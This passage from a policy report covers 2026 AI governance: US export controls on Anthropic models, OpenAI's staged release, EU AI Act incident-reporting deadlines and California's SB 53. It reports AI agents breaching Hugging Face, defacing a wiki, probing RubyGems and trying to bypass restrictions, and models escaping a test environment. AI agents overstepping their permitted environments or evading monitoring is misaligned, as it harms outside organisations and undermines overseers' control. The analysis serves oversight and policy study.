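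The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026).

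Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Press accounts say the suspension lasted two or two and a half weeks. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal, which describes the 26 June letter better than the letter that ended the controls. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which additional partners could have Mythos 5.

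Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. DW reports that his letter ending the controls, which Reuters saw, tied the decision to promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

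Anthropic published its own list of commitments. It would give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and its technical staff would work alongside the testers. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and provide computing power for government testing. Some of this continued work that had begun almost two years earlier, so the suspension doesn't account for all of it.

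Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before launch, but officials learned of the behaviour that worried them from another company. A reporting duty that applied only to developers might not have brought it to light either, since Anthropic regarded it as a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was or when a government should act on one. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the framework. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on added capability. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could have argued about the score before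 anyone switched the model off.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" notice, with which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something it sells. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown described the use of such a notice for AI models and access to them as unprecedented. Six days after the letter, members of the House wrote to Lutnick that it appeared to be a significant new application of export powers (published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

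According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But his letter covered foreign nationals from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The second provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

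It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner asks Fable a question and gets an answer. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

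Commerce could reply that access gives away more than it seems to, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do it. The essay finds the reply unconvincing because the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as an export of its source code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

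Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that some of a model's individual answers could instead count as controlled technology. But the letter covered the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Anthropic complied with the directive while disputing its merits.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

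On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

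Other accounts describe a larger role for officials. According to Park (2026), in *The Federal Gate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Park puts the number of partners at about 20. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, also reports approval customer by customer. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that it told the government who was taking part.

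The June executive order provides a weak basis for the restriction, although Park describes the restriction as a direct result of it. The order lets developers and officials choose trusted partners together, under a voluntary framework that officials had not yet completed, but gives officials no power to approve customers. The Next Web calls the access list a step beyond the order. OpenAI's account implies that a request was enough to bring about the restriction. The company cites no directive of the kind Anthropic received and says it was still helping the administration develop the framework.

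OpenAI also had its own reasons for releasing Sol in stages. In its tests, Sol could identify bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack unaided. OpenAI therefore placed the model below the "critical" level in its safety framework. It also said that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

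Even so, OpenAI objected to the government's part in the process. It said this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had agreed to the process because it thought this was the best way to make the model more widely available within weeks. It released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

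### How voluntary the scheme is

The order lets developers choose whether to show the government an unreleased model. In June, officials intervened in a different decision, about which customers may use a model that is ready for sale. A company could therefore be legally free to withhold information and still be unable to sell its product freely.

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ..." if they don't follow the order's pathway. The order itself sets no penalty for staying out of the scheme. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet.

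Taking part doesn't guarantee a smooth release. Anthropic let government testers examine Fable's safeguards before launch and discussed the new approach with agencies for weeks, but still received the letter. OpenAI briefed officials in advance and was asked to limit its customers. A developer might reasonably conclude that early contact makes a sudden shutdown less likely, or that it gives officials more time to find an objection.

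The pressure may also be weaker than Kessler made it sound. His bureau's legal theory is doubtful, and the more often officials use it, the more likely they are to lose in court. But even a company that expects to win eventually may not want its main product off the market while it waits for a ruling. Developers had no legal duty to share, but calling the arrangement "voluntary" leaves out most of what mattered to a developer deciding whether to share in the summer of 2026.

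Both companies asked for a more predictable process. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a transparent, fair procedure based on technical facts. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on model releases, but he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

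### The framework completed in August

The 60 days ended on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The following Monday, an unnamed White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials presented the final version to companies the next day but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so attendees have had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*.

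Most of what is known about the contents comes from that article and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The right-hand column below relies entirely on sources that Axios doesn't name, and the middle column comes from the published order.

| Matter | Executive order, June 2026 (Federal Register) | August framework, from unnamed sources (Axios) |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered models** | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
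| **Open models** | Not mentioned | Excluded, with a statement that the framework doesn't restrict them after release |
| **Time of submission** | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible |
| **Security** | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed access logs |
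| **Reviewers** | The NSA director decides the threshold | Officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge |
| **Incident reports** | Not mentioned | No process for companies to report incidents publicly |

The government and developers seem to rely on a mutual understanding of which models are covered. One source described the government's message to companies as being that they know when they are making a new frontier model. That may be enough for the three developers who commented on the draft, since they talk to officials regularly. A smaller company with an unusually capable model would have more trouble telling whether it was covered, and sources told Axios that many firms with less advanced systems would probably be left out. The NSA's classified threshold may be more exact, but officials share it with developers only at their discretion.

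Anyone can download an open model's weights, so its developer can't take it back after release, and a test before release would be especially useful. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, described the scheme as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never going to suit Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. An unnamed source in the same article said the scheme relies on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces". That explains why Chinese models aren't covered better than it explains why American open models are excluded.

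Asking for models close to release lets testers examine nearly the same product that customers will get, including its safeguards, and keeps them from spending weeks on a version that the developer later changes. But it also leaves the developer little time to act on a serious finding, and it misses the months in which a company may already be using the model internally. A developer can ask earlier whether a model will be covered, and officials would at least learn from the question that the model exists.

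During a test in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported that the breach had exposed a gap in the White House's plan. Its sources said there was no public process for reporting incidents, but they did not rule out that companies might tell officials privately. The White House said it was still working with industry on implementation. Companies also still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

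CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the framework's text, which apparently remained unpublished as of early December. The details in the table may therefore be incomplete or out of date.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. In the post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump asked the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious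 organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

The charter is known mainly from press reports. It calls for the force to address threats from AI while preventing overregulation that could stifle innovation and competition, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Within 120 days the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and propose better ways to respond, including under existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

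The force first met in the week of 12 October. It reportedly adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science and technology advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) adds that Clayton spoke of a "protocol and path" for implementing the September accord and continuing a dialogue with developers. According to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the force is also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

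Clayton has made incident reporting a central priority. He gave, as a reason to consider making it mandatory, a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a count of 20 incomplete applications, all made during testing between May and August. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a recurrence.

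The case suggests that the trigger for a mandatory report would be hard to write. Twenty unfinished visa forms injure nobody, so a rule that required reports only of death, injury or serious damage would miss them. Requiring a report of every unexpected action by an agent might produce more reports than officials could read. The federal agencies' October definition of "control incidents" could be a starting point. The force can recommend a reporting duty, but its announced job does not include imposing one.

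Its most recent known step concerns the voluntary accord. CNA reports that after the 3 December meeting, the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December. They are also to announce by then how they will keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

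The force's report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last of those dates, if its 120 days run from Trump's announcement. If they run from the adoption of the charter, the report is due about ten days later.

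## The case for fixed rules and the European Union's reporting regime

A company that wants to know what the US government expects under the August framework has to rely on its staff's memory of a document they couldn't copy. The comparable European Union text has been public since July 2025 and sets deadlines in days. Supporters of fixed rules want every developer to face terms like these, regardless of its relationship with the officials in office.

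### Arguments for a written duty

Mandatory reporting rules apply even to developers that would rather not share information. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) warns that without visibility into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. At a minimum, he wants mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of AI hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. He also suggests third-party audits, interview programmes and resident inspectors modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

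Barnett wants governments to have this information so that they can still halt or slow AI development if they decide to. They would need to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of one. He advises officials to act early because he expects no reliable warning that time is running out. Readers who think a halt will never be necessary have less reason to hurry. They might still want a duty to report, because governments learn little through a voluntary agreement about a company that refuses to sign it.

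Barnett also expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and to lobby against restraint. If they do, a government that waits until it urgently needs a reporting law will face stronger opposition to passing one. But he thinks this influence can be reversed, whereas developing a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

The argument from equal terms rests on competition. Barnett observes that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, and the same reasoning applies to companies. A developer that spends three weeks testing and documenting a model's hacking skills will launch later than a rival that skips the work. In September 2026 the heads of leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to strengthen their safety efforts after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé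 un incident de sécurité*. They may have been more willing to do this together than alone. Filling in a form is little work for a large developer, so equal terms matter mostly for the testing behind the form and for disclosures that would embarrass the company.

When enforcement began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the AI Act a "durable framework" that gives innovators "legal certainty", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A company that knows the trigger and the deadlines can plan around them before it starts training. Anthropic had no such opportunity before the letter that led it to switch off Fable 5. But the EU has changed its own timetable. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as Help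 Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original date.

Written duties also outlast the people in office. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments because White House officials told it to, and a White House request disrupted UK AISI's access to new American models. Changing the AI Act, by contrast, takes a vote of the European Parliament and of the member states' governments. A Commission spokesperson called the Act a "legal obligation" after OpenAI's agents misused an outside website, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, agenti fuori controllo*. Legislators can still amend such obligations, as the Omnibus shows, and a less determined Commission could enforce them weakly even if the text stayed the same.

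Finally, officials can more easily prove and punish a breach of a written rule. If a rule allows five days, they only have to compare the date when the company learned of an incident with the date of its report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier has warned developers that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures they plan to take (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer risks a fine if it gives the Commission a misleading answer to a formal request, whereas one that sends CAISI a vague account under a voluntary agreement risks a worse relationship.

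### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It calls these companies providers. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm.

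Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach this total in about two weeks. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and this period can start as soon as the provider knows that a model will pass the threshold, so the notice for a planned run can be due before training begins.

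According to CSET, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against digital and physical attack. Providers can't avoid these duties by publishing a model under an open licence, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The United States' August framework, by contrast, reportedly leaves out open models.

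Article 55 is short and general. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the providers of these models.

### The safety framework and the model report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents from each signatory. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages risk across all its models, and the Model Report covers a particular model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, receives both.

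In the framework, the company sets out when it will run quick tests during a model's development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as the model becomes more dangerous. It also gives officials an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The framework must also name the people responsible for each part of the process and explain whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over the decision to proceed.

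The company must obtain the internal approvals needed to confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. After launch, it must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or staff aren't following it.

The Model Report is more detailed. It describes the model's abilities, how the company trained it and how people have used it, including any work the model has done on developing or overseeing other models. It also explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The company must describe its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

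Along with test scores, the company has to explain how it ran each relevant evaluation and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It also has to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official who reads a sample can see if an answer that the company scored as a failure contains most of a working attack.

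The report must also include any available reports from independent evaluators who tested the model, or justify not using such evaluators. After launch, the company must normally give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It usually can't delay the publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Outsiders therefore have some protection against results going unpublished, as CAISI's now do.

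The company sends the AI Office its Model Report by the day the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version by that day and complete it within 15 business days. The interim version must include the reasons for proceeding and any developments that could change the wider risks from AI. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable one is due within a month.

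Signatories may redact the Model Report where national security laws that apply to them require it, an exception that could matter for American developers. If the US government classified a test result, a company might have to omit it from the report when launching a model in Europe.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

Under the Code, the deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm.

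| The model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

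Companies have longer to report a death than a hacking incident, probably because an attack on a network can still be spreading while officials wait. A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects, even without proof, that its model caused the harm.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. As with California's SB 53, this could reward a company for not looking for incidents. Samwald and colleagues' Code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to search for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents. A company that ignored these sources would break its commitments even if it reported every incident it knew about.

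The first report doesn't have to explain the root cause. The company can add that analysis in a later update or in the final report.

A company does not have to file an incident report for a near miss alone, but it may have to update its Model Report if the near miss casts serious doubt on the argument that the risks are acceptable.

### Signing the Code and staying out of it

The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list.

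The European Commission says signatories can expect less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Its *General FAQ* says they also gain the Commission's trust by being open about what they do.

It is less clear how much protection signing gives. CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act. But the Code's statement of objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. act legal takes a middle position, writing that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, consider the Code adequate for showing compliance.

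Suppose that two companies, only one of which has signed the Code, each take 12 days to report a serious breach of someone's network. The Commission can point out that the signatory broke its promise to report within five days. The other company can argue that 12 days was not an "undue delay", the Act's own standard, although the Commission might use the Code as evidence of what a careful company can manage. In both cases, any fine would have to rest on a breach of the Act.

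### A provider's calendar

Alder, the fictional developer, now sells in Europe and has signed the Code. On 1 March 2027 it allocates chips to train a model that it knows will be its first above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. It then meets each deadline on the last possible day.

| Date | Event or filing | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Alder learns that the model will pass the threshold | |
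| 15 March | Notice to the Commission | AI Act: two weeks |
| 12 April | Alder confirms its safety framework | Code: four weeks after the notice |
| 19 April | Unredacted framework to the AI Office | Code: five business days |
| 1 September | Launch, with the Model Report or an interim version | Code: by the time of launch |
| 22 September | Full Model Report, if Alder sent an interim one | Code: 15 business days |
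| 6 October | Alder learns that an agent using its model has broken into a shipping company's network and stolen customer records | |
| 11 October | First incident report | Code: five days |
| 8 November | Update on the incident | Code: four weeks |
| 19 November | Alder and the shipping company resolve the incident | |
| 18 January 2028 | Final incident report | Code: 60 days |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated Model Report | Code: six months |

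If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a port that counts as critical infrastructure, the first report would have been due on 8 October.

Alder has no scheduled filings between 19 April and 1 September. If its testers discover in June that the model can break into networks unaided, Alder can hold the result until the Model Report, unless the discovery makes it revise its framework. The AI Office knows that the model exists and how Alder intends to manage it, and it can ask questions, but in June it has no particular reason to ask about hacking.

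The October incident might also undermine Alder's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. If it does, Alder has to reassess the model and update its report within "a reasonable amount of time", then send the update within five business days of approving it. The Code therefore sets a fixed deadline for the incident report but not for the new risk assessment, and the assessment may matter more to officials deciding whether the model should stay on the market.

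If Alder hadn't signed, only the notice of 15 March would have the same fixed deadline.

### What the provider decides for itself

The Code requires each company to divide risks into tiers but lets the company decide where each tier begins. The company must define the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. Companies must cover certain risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

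Alder's top tier for hacking might begin when a model can find and exploit a flaw in a popular browser, while a competitor's might begin when a model can take over a well-defended company network. A model that could do the first but not the second would reach Alder's top tier but not the competitor's. Both companies could comply with the Code, yet officials who compared only the tiers would be misled. To compare the models properly, they would need to read the test results and samples.

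Companies also choose much of their method, including when to run the quick tests during development, how many risk scenarios to write, and how large a safety margin is "appropriate". They can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same aim. Samwald and colleagues want the chapter to allow better methods, and they ask readers to interpret it in light of its purpose because AI develops so quickly. This is close to the argument for flexible agreements, but here the company has to write down its choice and defend it to a regulator.

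The company also decides whether to launch. A signatory promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. The AI Office may disagree after reading the report, but the Code doesn't require the office's approval before launch.

The Code also leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The deadlines are precise, but a company first has to decide whether a breach is "serious", and it can avoid every deadline by deciding that it isn't.

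### The Commission's powers and first requests

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen summarises its main powers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access to the model to do so. Under Article 93 it can order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

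The fines also apply to companies that give false, incomplete or misleading answers or refuse access to a model. The parties can still negotiate what the provider must do before the Commission issues an order under Article 93. The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the Commission to issue more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for employees and contractors, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its provider. These channels could give officials information that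 a provider has withheld.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, this second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

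Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the world's most advanced models were among the recipients, but the Commission did not publish their names. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. He had found the AI Office very cooperative before August. Arab48 reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Receiving a request did not mean that a company had broken the law.

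European officials have also begun testing models. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. He doesn't report that the Commission had to use its powers to get that access.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

On 7 September Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report but declined to say when it arrived. He was answering questions about DseWiki, a German website for software developers that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board. Between May and July, 3,103 agents made 14,666 changes to its pages, according to independent researchers cited in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some agents also tried to bypass their restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

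ABC Color and Cornelißen both connect the report with the wiki, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had reported the July attack on Hugging Face and sent no report about the wiki. A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, partly by looking for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws.

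Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The company could plausibly say that a defaced wiki doesn't qualify. But officials need to know about smaller incidents too if they are to notice that agents from the same developer keep leaving their permitted environments. In these two cases, outside researchers made the incidents public.

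A second dispute concerns models that a company is still testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that aren't yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a closed test and attacks real systems, as OpenAI's unreleased models did at Hugging Face. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably puts that attack outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

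If Küsters is right, the EU's duty is weakest for unreleased models, about which outsiders know least. Lawmakers and legal experts were already discussing in September whether to amend the Act. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack anyway and also disclosed it publicly, so the report is weak evidence that the duty led the company to share information it would otherwise have withheld.

Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases. By 14 October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The investigation has raised the same question about models that escape a test. If the Commission brings a case over an unreported incident, a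 court may have to settle that question.

### China's filing requirement

China goes beyond a duty to report and requires approval for many public AI services. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They call this step a filing, but in practice companies wait for regulators to accept it before launching. In Europe, by contrast, Alder can launch on 1 September without waiting for the AI Office to reply to its Model Report. The Commission would have to take action to restrict the model later, whereas Chinese regulators can prevent a launch by not accepting the filing.

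## Reporting duties in United States law

The United States had a national reporting duty for about fifteen months. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Companies developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

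### The federal duty that lapsed

Companies had to describe the training and the security around it, and report who owned the model's weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

The order didn't set a schedule for these reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring each company to check every quarter whether it was doing covered work or planned to within six months. If so, the company would notify the department and then answer its questions within 30 days. The department never finished the rule, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

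Little is known about what officials learned from the reporting requirement. The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report, and the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year. The department didn't publish the companies' answers, so outsiders can't compare them with what the testing agreements of August 2024 produced.

The federal reporting duty did not outlast the president who created it, although supporters of fixed rules say that written duties outlast the officials who wrote them. The president had created it alone, so his successor could end it the same way. State legislatures have since passed duties that are harder to undo.

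### Who SB 53 covers and what they publish

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, as archived by AGORA, has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, which CalMatters (2025) describes as its only targets, but smaller frontier developers have some duties too.

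Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on civil penalties covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that misses the deadline for reporting an incident breaks the law without facing the fine a large one would.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that no human is meaningfully supervising, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

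The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, how it protects unreleased weights and when it uses outside testers. The law doesn't set a standard for how demanding these measures should be. According to the California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), it only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. But once a company publishes its framework, it must follow it, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. This makes published promises more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

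The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It can include this information in the system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model. These duties apply even to a release to a few trusted partners, since the law defines deployment as making a model available to any third party for use. They don't apply when the developer gives someone the model mainly for evaluation.

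Unlike the federal order, SB 53 doesn't require notice that a training run has begun. The only regular report it requires on unreleased models is the summary that large developers send the state about the risks of internal use. This summary only has to cover "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that made none that quarter has nothing to send, though its framework must explain how it assesses such risks.

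### What counts as an incident

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
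- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply when nobody has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a developer's best model and no one is hurt, the theft by itself is not reportable. A break-in by an AI agent that copies a company's customer records is also not reportable, unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way described or the damage reached the catastrophic level. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting either incident if the breach is serious.

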